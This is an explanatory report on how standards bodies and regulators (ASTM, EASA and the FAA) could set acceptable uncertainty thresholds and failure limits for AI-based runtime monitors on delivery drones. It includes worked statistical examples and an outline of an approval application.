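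The current edition of ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) sets performance thresholds without prescribing a design. It applies to drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots and encounter a crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. It does not cover avoiding birds, terrain or obstacles. For collisions between drones, it defines the metric but does not yet set thresholds.

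Even in this field, people do not always agree on a number. RTCA, a US standards organisation, wrote DO-365, which sets performance requirements for larger remotely piloted aircraft to keep well clear of traffic. According to an extract published by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, some committee members objected while the standard was being developed that nobody had set a top-level performance requirement from which to derive the detailed ones. The FAA set up a safety panel in response.

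### What a risk ratio can hide

A risk ratio can compare decisions made under uncertainty without fixing a limit on the uncertainty itself. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's drone delivery company, simulated 10,000 encounters between a delivery drone and crewed aircraft. The drone estimated an intruder's direction well but its distance poorly. One policy steered directly away from where the intruder would probably pass. The other allowed for the poor distance estimate by steering away from the whole geometric plane in which the intruder was likely to be. The first policy had a risk ratio of 8.27% and the second 3.47%, so allowing for the uncertainty prevented more than half of the collisions that remained under the first policy.

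But the ratio depended heavily on the test. Without avoidance, 980 encounters ended in a collision, 566 of them with hot-air balloons, which both policies avoided in all but one case. Leaving out the balloons raises the ratios to 19.3% and 8.0%. The test could also change which policy had the lower ratio. With half the vertical space for manoeuvring, the second policy's ratio rose to 12.7%, above the first policy's 8.8%, because the second usually steers up or down.

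These ratios also cannot be compared with ASTM's limit of 0.30, because Callari and colleagues counted collisions within spaces far smaller than the usual near-miss zone. A balloon had to come within 17.5 metres, and any other aircraft within 7 metres horizontally and 3.5 metres vertically. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, argue that assumptions about the simulated remote pilot can also decisively affect the result. A limit therefore needs a test method to go with it, and ASTM has published one in its *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025).

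### What decision uncertainty lacks

Researchers built the traffic models behind these tests from large amounts of data. For the models used to develop ACAS X, the newest family of collision avoidance systems, Katz and colleagues describe nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Regulators, manufacturers, operators, and pilot and controller unions then discussed the results in committees, often with independent evaluations. In service, the equipment broadcasts a report whenever it tells a pilot to manoeuvre, so analysts can find problems that the simulations missed. Little of this exists for decision uncertainty:

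| Basis for agreement | Satellite navigation | Detect and avoid | Decision uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared quantity | Position error in metres | Near misses | None, since scores have different scales |
| Model of the hazard | Formula for combining errors | Traffic models based on radar data | None for how often planners face hard choices |
| Way to check the truth | Receivers at surveyed points | Recorded and simulated flight paths | Partly expert judgement |
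| Data from service | Records of satellite faults | Automatic reports of advisories | No common reporting |

The shared quantity is the easiest gap to fill, because a standard could borrow the risk ratio. A laboratory would fly the same simulated missions with and without the monitor and compare the number of crashes. In the symbols of the earlier formula, where λ is the rate of dangerous situations, the ratio would be:

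m + (1 − m)r + fc/λ

With the earlier values, missed detections and failed recoveries contribute 1.0%, and crashes during unnecessary landings add 0.1%, for a ratio of about 0.011. This measure works for any score, and it penalises both missed detections and false alarms that cause crashes. It would need a separate limit on harmless false alarms.

The lack of a hazard model is a harder problem. Superialist, the monitor that Khatiri and colleagues built, missed 13% of unsafe flights in one set of simulations and 48% in another, where a different program had placed the boxes. Those miss rates are the lowest risk ratios it could have achieved, even if every alarm had led to a perfect recovery. Under a limit of 0.30, it might pass on the first set but would fail on the second. To choose a fair set of missions, a committee would need to know how often delivery drones meet narrow gaps, glass walls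 or low sun, and operators would have to pool their flight records to provide that information.

### Certifying AI with a statistical test

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners, proposes a common test for certifying AI systems in general. The developer must define the system's domain of use statistically, set minimum performance requirements according to the risk, and show that the system meets them on independent samples from that domain.

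The definition of the domain has to include how testers draw the samples. The paper's example is a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. If testers pick parts at random, a system that judges every blue part correctly and every red part incorrectly scores 80%. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, a system has to judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly to score 80%. A drone could similarly score well overall because of good results near brick, despite poor ones near glass, as in the earlier calibration example.

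The white paper leaves the choice of thresholds mainly to the applicant. Developers derive the first thresholds from the business case and any legal obligations, then refine them through a risk analysis. Even the strictness of the statistical test depends on how much remaining risk developers are willing to bear. That may be reasonable for scratched paint, where the manufacturer pays for most mistakes, but people under a drone's route bear a risk that the developer does not.

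To be likely to pass a test of this kind, a system must also perform much better than the stated limit. Suppose a drone monitor must show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 0.8% of dangerous situations. As calculated earlier, it could pass with no misses in about 375 independent situations, or with one miss in about 590. A monitor that truly misses 0.4%, half the limit, would pass the 375-situation test only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to miss no more than about 0.03%. Developers can improve their chances by paying for a longer test, which favours large companies unless a standard provides a shared set of simulated missions.

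Levy and Perl (2026) propose in *Bounding the Black Box* that an authority rather than the developer set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs. A statistical test would then show whether the system complies. They compare the authority's decision to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Engineering cannot determine the right probability, so they want the authority to state it publicly before the test.

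They are right to separate the two steps, but their example is too ambitious. For automatic braking in a car, they adopt aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours and propose calculating the number of samples with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound. If that limit is read as a failure probability of one in a billion per sample, showing with 99% confidence that the system meets it would take about 2.3 billion billion samples, even if the system never failed. At a million samples a second, the test would last 73,000 years. An authority can use their approach for a limit such as 0.8%, but would need other evidence for extremely rare failures.

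### The case for a common level

The most practical benefit of a common standard is that it makes monitors comparable. If it required every monitor's risk ratio to be reported on the same missions, a buyer or an authority could rank the monitors. Nobody can rank them using scores of 0.3 from two different networks. Aircraft and software also cross borders, which is why Eding Yi, writing for the World Economic Forum, calls for common standards. Yi wants regulators and operators to define which decisions software may make alone, which need a human's confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency subject to later review. No international rulebook of this kind exists yet.

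A common level of acceptable uncertainty would also protect people who have no say in the flight. Underhill and colleagues start from the principle that meeting a drone should be no more dangerous for a crewed aircraft than meeting another crewed aircraft. Levy and Perl object to developers hiding judgements about acceptable risk in a training objective or threshold, where the people affected cannot see or contest them.

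A delivery company that tolerates more missed detections can interrupt fewer flights and charge less, and its rivals may feel they have to follow. A failure limit that binds every company removes that advantage, but only if it is enforced, because a company that ignores the limit gains even more when its rivals comply.

### The case against a common level

One objection is that an early standard can preserve the assumptions of its time. This happened with TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large aircraft have carried since the 1990s. Katz and colleagues describe how its rules suited the surveillance equipment and traffic of that decade but produced many unnecessary alerts as airspace became busier. Even small changes to the rules needed extensive analysis. Researchers proposed a different approach in the 2000s, which led to ACAS X. Similarly, a committee that now wrote a limit on visible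 inconsistency for drones with a single forward camera might have to rewrite it for drones with cameras on every side.

However, the TCAS standard prescribes the system's logic in detail, which is much more restrictive than setting a failure limit. The risk ratio outlasted the old logic because it could also measure the new system's performance. Committees can also revise numerical limits. In July 2025, ASTM International opened *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), whose first task is to refine the risk ratios. The committee will consider the work of Underhill and colleagues, who think better modelling could justify looser limits, and several university studies, including ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024). Lock-in is therefore a strong argument against a score limit but a weaker one against a failure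 limit.

Gaming is harder to prevent. Levy and Perl warn that if the range of inputs is badly chosen, a certificate could show compliance with a flawed metric rather than safety in use. A developer could fill a test with easy cases, as happened by chance with the balloons in Amazon's figures, or train the monitor on the published missions. A developer could also repeat the test until the monitor passes. A monitor that misses exactly 0.8% of dangerous situations has a 5% chance of passing the test above, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts on fresh samples. An independent laboratory could reduce these problems by keeping some missions secret, reporting results for each condition and recording every failed attempt. Accident and incident reports would provide a further check if operators counted incidents in the same way. ASTM's planned revision also has to deal with this,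 since operators may log different stand-ins for a mid-air collision.

The third objection is that missions differ. Schweighofer and colleagues consider quality requirements highly specific to each use. ASTM International's plan for its *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements* allows risk limits that differ from those in its existing standard. But only the numbers need to change between missions, and the method can stay the same. Satellite navigation uses one formula and a table of alert limits for both ocean flight and runway approaches, and a drone standard could have a table of failure limits for farmland, suburbs and city centres.

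### What a standard could fix first

A committee that started now could justify a common test, but not yet a common acceptable level. It could define a dangerous event that any observer can recognise, such as passing within a set distance of an obstacle, and require developers to report missed detections, false alarms and the shortest warning times for each condition. It could also specify the simulated missions, what counts as one observation, the assumed reaction time of the remote pilot and the number of attempts allowed. The committee could do all this without agreeing on what decision uncertainty is or how a monitor should measure it.

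Until the committee sets a numerical limit, applicants would propose their own failure limits, based on the accident rate that the authority tolerates, and publish them with their results. The committee might never do so, leaving each company's proposal as the norm. A standard could guard against this by setting a date for the first failure limits and by requiring operators to report alarms and near-collisions in a common format from the start. ASTM has taken the first step of this approach for collisions between drones by agreeing on the metric, but it has not agreed on the limit.

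## Getting approval in Europe

No standard sets an acceptable level of decision uncertainty yet, so an applicant in Europe has to propose one and defend it. For example, a company might want to deliver parcels across a suburb with a drone 2 metres wide that flies at up to 30 metres per second. A neural network picks the path, and a runtime monitor computes an uncertainty score. If the score crosses the threshold, the drone holds position and then lands, unless the remote pilot, who supervises ten drones, chooses otherwise.

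European drone rules mostly concern how often a flight may harm somebody, so they apply the same way whether the score measures internal doubt or visible inconsistency. EASA's separate guidance on AI mainly covers internal doubt.

### Open, specific and certified

The EU sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the open category need no authorisation, but the drone must stay within the pilot's sight and below 120 metres, which rules out most deliveries. The certified category is for the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, and its rules resemble those for crewed aircraft.

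The delivery company falls between them, in the specific category. It has to assess the risk of its operation and apply to a national aviation authority for an operational authorisation. The usual method is the specific operations risk assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. EASA's 2025 guidance material for the drone regulation contains the current version, SORA 2.5.

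### From a suburb to an assurance level

The company first works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. For a drone up to 3 metres wide and no faster than 35 metres per second, the class is 4 over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre and 6 over a suburb with up to 5,000. Each class represents roughly ten times the risk of the one below, so a parachute that makes a fall about 90% less likely to kill someone lowers the company's class from 6 to 5.

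Next comes the air risk class, which runs from a, where the drone should hardly ever meet a crewed aircraft, to d, for busy airspace. Low flights over built-up areas outside controlled airspace usually start in class c. The two classes together give a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI:

| Final ground risk class | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
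| 2 or lower | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

An operation above class 7 belongs in the certified category. The delivery company's ground risk alone puts it at level IV, so it would stay there even in emptier airspace.

Level IV corresponds to at most about one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours. The earlier worked example used the same rate, so if the company's other figures are also the same, its monitor may miss at most 0.8% of dangerous situations. SORA supplies only the crash rate, and the company has to justify the other figures.

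The level also determines how thoroughly the company must meet SORA's operational safety objectives. Version 2.5 has 17 of them, down from 24, including maintenance, crew training, radio links and bad weather. For each one, the company has to show that its measure is good enough and that the evidence for it is strong enough.

### Where the monitor could earn credit

No SORA objective addresses decision uncertainty or requires a threshold for it. The company therefore has to use its monitor to support a claim that SORA recognises.

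The best fit is the objective that the drone's design should take system safety and reliability into account. Without the monitor, bad decisions would cause one crash per 1,000 hours. The company needs one per 100,000, so the monitor and the recovery function have to reduce the rate by a factor of 100. Other objectives cover human error, but a planner that picks a bad route is neither a human error nor a broken component. The company should therefore agree with the authority early on that a bad decision by working software counts as a failure under this objective.

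The parachute should have its own trigger, such as a sensor that detects a fall, because a monitor based on the uncertainty score could miss too many crashes. Suppose the parachute prevents 95% of deaths when it opens. To keep the 90% reduction that lowered the ground risk class, it must open in at least 94.7% of crashes, so the monitor could miss no more than about 5%. Superialist, the hesitation monitor that Khatiri and colleagues built, missed 13% of unsafe flights in its better test. At that miss rate, the parachute would prevent only 83% of deaths.

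SORA does set numerical targets for avoiding collisions with crewed aircraft. In air risk class c, the drone's detect-and-avoid system should have a risk ratio of at most 0.33. An uncertainty monitor could make the drone give way earlier when it has a poor estimate of an intruder's distance, but the company would have to show that this lowers the risk ratio.

Containment, which means keeping the drone out of neighbouring areas, is the last candidate. According to *Treatment of uncertainty in drone design verification* (Yilmaz and Selvik, 2023), EASA expects a drone at level III or above to leave its planned volume no more than once per 1,000 flight hours, and to cross the safety buffer around that volume no more than once per million flight hours. A monitor that lands the drone when its position becomes doubtful would help meet the first limit. For the second, a simple boundary check with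 its own position sensor is much easier to verify.

If the company claims credit for the monitor in several places, one fault in the monitor could undermine all the claims. The risk assessment has to count that fault as a common cause rather than multiply the benefits together.

### Verifying the design

The national authority decides whether the company may fly, but someone else may need to check the drone's design. According to Yilmaz and Selvik, the requirements become stricter as the assurance level rises. At levels I and II, a product marking or the manufacturer's declaration may be enough. At levels III and IV, the applicant needs either a design verification report from EASA or a declaration supported by evidence. At levels V and VI, the applicant needs a type certificate.

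For the middle levels, EASA wrote a special condition called SC Light-UAS in 2020. A special condition is a set of requirements for a design that the ordinary airworthiness rules do not cover properly. SC Light-UAS sets objectives, and the applicant proposes a means of compliance for each. A means of compliance must specify something measurable about the drone and how the applicant will demonstrate it, for example by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The application also includes a description of the design, the SORA risk assessment, a verification programme and a schedule.

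Yilmaz and Selvik criticised this arrangement because applicants could not tell in advance what EASA would accept. They distinguished uncertainty, the possibility that a result will differ from the prediction, from strength of knowledge, the quality of the information behind the prediction. Both ideas apply to the applicant's case for approval, not to the drone's calculations in flight.

To measure strength of knowledge, they used scores from AW-Drones, a project that had searched existing standards for ways to meet the special condition. The project rated each proposal from 0 to 9 and recommended the 52% that scored above 5. It recommended 51 of the 76 proposals based on ASTM standards but only one of the 20 based on ISO standards. Common faults were requirements too general to test against, poor adaptation to drones and missing verification methods.

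They also reported that only four applicants had received design verification reports in two years. Those reports covered containment, as for Volocopter's VC200, or reduced harm on impact, as for Dronus's K250, and none covered the operational safety objectives. Yilmaz and Selvik attribute this to the gaps in knowledge, which is plausible, but they do not show how many companies applied or why applications failed. The AW-Drones scores measure only how well a standard fits the rules, so they do not show how applicants fared with it.

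EASA has since filled some gaps. By 2023 it had accepted an ASTM parachute standard for drones up to 3 metres and 25 kilograms, which the delivery company could use if its drone is light enough. In summer 2025 it consulted on level III means of compliance for two objectives, one on materials and configuration control and the other on the flight manual, but neither helps with a threshold.

Strength of knowledge is still a useful idea for this applicant. Suppose two companies report that their monitors miss 0.7% of dangerous situations. One tested on 21 obstacle layouts in a single simulator, and the other on hundreds of layouts in two simulators, with some real flights as a check. The first company has much weaker evidence for its figure. A reviewer can see this difference only if each company lists its assumptions, says what supports them and recalculates the result with less favourable values.

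### Which AI level the drone has

EASA's guidance on AI is separate from SORA. The latest final version is Concept Paper Issue 02, which EASA published in March 2024. It covers machine learning, and classifies each system by how much authority the human user keeps:

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the user's decision | Full |
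| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with an override for safety | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

At level 2, the user must be able to intervene in everything the system does. A pilot with ten delivery drones can't follow each one that closely. EASA's example of level 3A is a person who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert, so the delivery drone almost certainly belongs at that level. If there is doubt, EASA wants the applicant to assume the higher level.

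The threshold matters more at level 3A than at any lower level, because the pilot's authority depends on the alert. If the monitor misses a danger, the pilot has no prompt to intervene. The classification also stays fixed, so a company cannot claim level 2 for periods when the pilot is watching only one drone.

A drone with an ordinary planner could still come under this guidance if its monitor is a neural network, such as Superialist, which watches commands from other software. A monitor that only counts reversals in the commanded heading would not bring the drone under the guidance.

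### Objectives, and the numbers in them

EASA words the concept paper as objectives, most of them with "anticipated" means of compliance that may change. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that EASA does not specify the tools or methods for meeting them. EASA (2026) added a list of questions for authorities in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation chiefs. That paper is the source for the last row below:

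| Subject | EASA's wording | Is there a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment (SA-01) | "identifying and addressing specificities introduced by AI/ML usage" | None of its own; existing safety targets apply |
| Performance metrics (under SA-01) | "define metrics to evaluate the AI/ML constituent performance" | The applicant proposes it |
| Confidence in outputs (introduction to SA-01) | AI "may be able to estimate uncertainties associated with their outputs" | Silent |
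| Operational design domain (DA-03) | "define the set of parameters" | The applicant proposes the ranges |
| Inputs outside that domain (under SA-01) | "Establish the monitoring capabilities" | Silent on how many the monitor may miss |
| Monitoring in service (SA-03) | "define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods" | The applicant proposes them |
| Later changes | "change management" | Silent |

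So EASA sets no acceptable level of decision uncertainty in any of these. The closest it comes is saying that the risk from introducing AI should be no higher than from an equivalent traditional system. That comparison works for a network that replaces an existing landing aid, but it is harder to apply to a delivery drone, whose traditional equivalent might be a van or a drone that flies a fixed route and cannot avoid obstacles.

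EASA says the applicant should list every source of uncertainty and classify it as aleatory (the paper's word for aleatoric) or epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty should be as small as is practical, and any calculation has to allow for what remains without compromising safety. Epistemic uncertainty falls under the requirements for training data and learning. Because the classification depends on the model, the applicant should record the reason for each one.

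EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which covers the conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain, which covers those for the AI part alone. Werner and colleagues say that the operational design domain must give the distribution of each condition as well as its range. For example, a company that flies from dawn to dusk would also have to state that 40% of its deliveries are at dusk, because the monitor may miss more in poor light.

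EASA expects a monitor that detects inputs outside the domain, a way for the AI part to keep behaving as intended when it receives them, and a way for the whole system to stay safe once conditions exceed its own limits. EASA acknowledges that detecting such inputs is much harder for camera images than for a few sensor readings.

### Turning test results into a failure probability

The concept paper is most useful to this applicant for an example of how to get from performance metrics to a probability that a safety assessment can use. Applied to the monitor, the method goes roughly like this:

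1. Describe the inputs and outputs precisely, including any ordinary software before or after the network.
2. List the ways it can fail, such as a missed detection, a late alarm or a false alarm.
3. Choose metrics and set early targets for them. Here, the main target is to miss no more than 0.8% of dangerous situations.
4. Convert the metrics into a failure probability.
5. Add a margin for new situations, on which a network usually does worse than on its development data.
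6. Work out how later software changes the probability, for instance by requiring two alarms in a row.
7. Find the conditions with unusually many errors and deal with them separately.
8. Write the safety requirements that follow.

The margin in the fifth step can decide the result. The difference between the error on development data and the error on new data is called the generalisation gap:

E_out = E_in + gap

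Suppose the monitor misses 0.3% of dangerous situations in the development data, and the company can show that the gap is at most 0.4 percentage points. The estimate is 0.7%, which just meets the target. If the company could show only that the gap was below 2 points, the estimate would be 2.3%, and the company would need a stronger bound, perhaps by constraining how the network learns, or a different system design.

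A fresh test set can support the same figure more directly. With four misses in about 1,300 independent dangerous situations, the company could be 95% confident that the true miss rate was below about 0.7%. EASA warns that applicants must take into account that such errors are averages. It also acknowledges in a footnote that linking machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is challenging and needs further study.

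### How far a monitor can make up for the network

EASA may allow a monitor to compensate for a network that nobody can fully explain. If the evidence on learning and explainability falls short, the applicant may need to add a layer of protection. Monzon Diaz's *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation* gives the example of real-time monitoring with a conventional backup system. Cima and colleagues had left open whether a runtime monitor could compensate in this way.

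The extra layer cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment, the security assessment or the description of the system. Where an applicant duplicates a function for reliability, EASA also wants a check that the errors of the supposedly independent parts are uncorrelated. If a monitor used the same camera as the planner, the applicant would need convincing evidence that their errors are uncorrelated.

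Aviation software is assigned a development assurance level according to how serious its errors could be, with A and B the strictest. EASA says it will initially accept only AI parts below those two levels, and it rules out lowering the level of items inside an AI part. If the delivery company's safety assessment put its planner at level B, adding a neural-network monitor would not solve the problem, but moving the critical task to conventional software might.

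### The position in December 2026

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is now turning it into rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference, divides the work into a general framework and later adaptations for each area of aviation. The regulations EASA will amend include the two that govern drones and their operation.

The first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with means of compliance and guidance. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes it as technical guidance for industry and the first of two steps. The proposal covers AI that assists people (level 1) or works in a team with them (level 2), so it does not cover a delivery drone at level 3A.

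AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but the dates in EASA's comment tool run to 10 March 2026, a month longer. Ryan reported that EASA had still not issued its responses on 10 September. The second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to drones and other areas, and it had not yet appeared either. There appears to be no record of a later change in either.

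Issue 02 of the concept paper defines level 3 but gives guidance only for levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03, from June 2026, extends the guidance to level 3. It discusses advanced automation in which the human is remote or absent, and adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error. EASA took comments on the proposal until 12 August and describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Issue 03 is the document closest to the delivery company's case, but it is a draft of non-binding guidance.

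The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, affects the company mainly through these aviation rules. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules on AI must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA says its 2025 proposal responds to those requirements, which include risk management, good data, transparency and human oversight. The Act also requires developers to test high-risk systems against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose. It does not set the thresholds, so the applicant again has to choose them.

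An applicant who needs an answer sooner might ask about a special condition. EASA issued one for machine learning, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after companies proposed neural networks in certification projects. It requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper. But the condition supplements the rules for small aeroplanes, and the concept paper covers only level 1. EASA named none of the projects, and no approval under the condition appears to have been published by December 2026. The published design verification reports for drones don't cover an uncertainty threshold.

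That leaves the company two realistic routes. It can put one pilot in charge of each drone, with the time and controls to intervene in every action, and argue for level 2. This would fit the published guidance but probably ruin the business. Or it can apply at level 3A through SORA and SC Light-UAS, and agree with EASA which parts of the concept papers to use for this project. Before it sets the threshold, the company should ask for the early, non-binding technical talks that EASA recommends for new uses of AI. The agency should find the case somewhat familiar, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists spotting obstacles on a delivery pad among the uses of AI for drones.

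### What the applicant would file

The exact contents would depend on the national authority and on what EASA agreed to verify, but a sound application would include:

- **The operation.** Routes, population below, weather limits, the number of drones per pilot, and uses for which the drone is not suitable.
- **The SORA assessment.** The ground and air risk classes, the assurance level, and separate evidence for the parachute, containment and collision avoidance.
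- **The AI level.** The reasons for choosing 3A and a realistic account of what the pilot can do in normal and abnormal situations.
- **The accident calculation.** The tolerable crash rate, the share allotted to bad decisions, the rate of dangerous situations and the chance that recovery fails, each with a range and a source.
- **The threshold.** The definition of the score, the value, the response, the longest delay before the response begins, and who may change any of them.
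- **The operational design domain.** A range and a distribution for each condition, with evidence that the training and test data match, and results for inputs outside it.
- **The test results.** Missed detections, late alarms and false alarms for each condition, the number of independent situations, and the margin added for new ones.
- **Recovery trials.** Landings after real and false alarms, including with a dazzled camera, and pilots' reaction times while they supervise ten drones.
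- **Independence.** Evidence that the monitor, the planner and the recovery function do not fail together.
- **The tools.** A description of any AI that sorted or labelled the reference flights. EASA suggests that such a tool may not need its own approval if someone independently checks all its output, so the company should say who did.
- **Means of compliance.** The standard or method used for each requirement, with its known gaps and the company's reasons for thinking it sufficient.
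- **Monitoring in service.** The data that the drone records, a target for each metric, how often the company reviews it, and the value at which flights stop.
- **Later changes.** Which changes to the camera, network, threshold or routes require new tests. Operators must also apply for an updated authorisation after a significant change to the operation or to its safety measures, so the company should propose in advance how far the threshold can move before that applies.

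## Getting approval in the United States

The delivery company could fly the same drone over an American suburb under an exemption, a type certificate or, once the FAA finishes the rule, Part 108. None of the three sets an acceptable level of decision uncertainty, so the company would again have to propose one. All three mainly concern what happens to the aircraft and the people near it, so they apply whether the uncertainty score measures internal doubt or visible inconsistency.

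### Waivers and exemptions

Flights beyond the pilot's sight currently depend on a "web of waivers and exemptions" (NBAA, *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published*, 2025). A waiver lets an operator depart from a particular rule under stated conditions. Part 107, the rules for drones under 55 pounds, does not allow a waiver for carrying other people's goods for pay beyond the pilot's sight. The delivery company would therefore need an air carrier certificate, plus an exemption that lets the drone fly without the usual airworthiness approval. The FAA decides on such exemptions based on the drone's size, weight and speed and where it will fly.

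The company would describe its monitor as one of the measures that keep the flights safe. The FAA might write the threshold into the conditions of the exemption, refer to a manual that contains it, or leave it out. The company should find out which before it starts flying, because this determines whether it can later raise the threshold from 0.35 to 0.40 without asking the FAA.

An exemption can closely fit one operation, but it does little to help the next applicant. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry's trade association AUVSI, says the patchwork of exemptions has limited how far operators can expand. An exemption is also weak evidence of an acceptable uncertainty threshold, since the FAA may have accepted a poor monitor because the route was over empty fields.

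### Type certification as a special class

A type certificate takes longer to get and covers the design wherever its limitations allow it to fly. The usual airworthiness rules were written for aircraft with a cockpit and people on board, so the FAA certifies drones as a special class and publishes criteria for each design. Matternet's M2, which carries medical supplies, became the first delivery drone with an FAA type certificate in September 2022.

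The process centres on durability and reliability testing. The applicant flies the drone for an agreed number of hours, which depends on the risk to people below. The flights cover the full range of wind, temperature, weight and route complexity in which the drone will operate. If one pilot will supervise ten drones, the tests have to include that ratio. No failure may lead to a crash, a loss of control, an escape from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area.

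The applicant must also deliberately cause probable failures, such as a lost radio link, and show that the drone stays under control and inside its operating area. The software criteria for the M2 required the applicant to test all software that could affect safe flight, record every change to it and have a system for reporting defects. They did not require the applicant to show how often the software makes a bad decision.

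### What failure-free hours leave unproved

Flight testing of this kind works well for faults that appear often, such as overheating motors, but provides much less evidence about rare, uncertain decisions. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a failure show with 95% confidence only that failures occur less than once per 100 hours.

In the earlier worked example, the drone met one dangerous situation per 1,000 flight hours, and the recovery function failed after 0.2% of correct alarms. With those figures, drones with very different monitors would have these chances of finishing the test without a crash from a bad decision:

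| Test hours | Failure rate ruled out | No monitor | Monitor misses 10% | Monitor misses 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per 100 hours | 74% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 1 per 10,000 hours | Almost none | 5% | 74% |

A drone with no monitor would pass a 300-hour test about three times in four. Even a 3,000-hour test would barely distinguish a monitor that misses 0.8% of dangerous situations from one that misses 10%. The company allows one crash from a bad decision per 100,000 hours, and confirming that the drone meets this limit would take about 300,000 hours without such a crash.

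False alarms, on the other hand, show up quickly. If the drone gives one per 100 flight hours and each ends in a landing outside the recovery area, it has only a 5% chance of passing the 300-hour test. A company could therefore improve its chance of passing by raising the monitor's threshold until false alarms almost disappear. The monitor might then miss 10% of dangerous situations instead of 0.8%, but the test would be unlikely to reveal the difference, since the chance of a crash from a bad decision in 300 hours would rise only from 0.3% to 3%.

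The best remedy is to create the dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. The FAA already expects applicants to cut the radio link on purpose, and the company could offer trials with narrow gaps, glass walls and low sun as similar evidence. It would still simulate most of the roughly 375 situations needed to support a miss rate below 0.8%, with enough real flights to show that the simulator is realistic. The company should also set the threshold before the reliability test begins and report every alarm, including those that ended harmlessly.

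### Part 108 and automated decisions

Part 108 would replace much of this case-by-case work with general rules. The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) published the proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, on 7 August 2025, and it describes its requirements as performance-based. Instead of applying for a type certificate, a manufacturer would declare that its design meets industry standards the FAA has accepted. Any limit on decision uncertainty would probably have to come from those standards, because the proposal itself doesn't appear to set one. ASTM's standard for runtime assurance would be an obvious candidate, but it doesn't set an acceptable miss rate either.

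The proposal would also change what happens after an alarm. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that flight coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems rather than steer the aircraft directly. Many operators objected that this effectively rules out traditional piloting.

For the delivery company, it would rule out relying on a skilled pilot to save a bad landing. Suppose the automatic landing fails 1% of the time and pilots rescue four out of five of those failures by hand. The failure rate is then 0.2%, which in the earlier example was low enough to allow a monitor that missed 0.8% of dangerous situations. Without manual control, the failure rate is 1% again, which is too high for any monitor to be good enough.

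The right-of-way rules are also disputed. According to Ryan, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to Part 108 drones in some circumstances, but not near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Pilots can't give way to a 2-metre-wide drone they haven't seen, so the company should not assume that their duty to yield will reduce dangerous encounters. In January 2026, the FAA reopened the comment period to seek more views on this issue. A later Government Accountability Office report found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

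Part 108 is not yet in force and its final text may differ from the proposal, so a company applying now needs an exemption or a type certificate. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December 2026, sixteen months after the proposal. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal regulations before publication, had held the final version since 10 July. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 8 December that the deadline had passed during the review, which was still under way.

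### The FAA's roadmap for AI

The main US document on AI in aircraft is the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024. It is a plan for developing methods and does not set an acceptable level of uncertainty or a maximum rate of missed detections. The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for systems that finish learning before they fly. Those rules require a system to perform its intended function and its designer to reduce the effects of any failure to an acceptable level.

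The FAA calls such systems "learned AI" because they stay fixed in service, unlike "learning AI", which keeps changing while it operates. A learned system can go through approval once, then again for each new version. No version of a learning system lasts long enough to approve, so the designer would have to justify the learning process itself. The FAA gives that problem a lower priority and says it may need new regulations.

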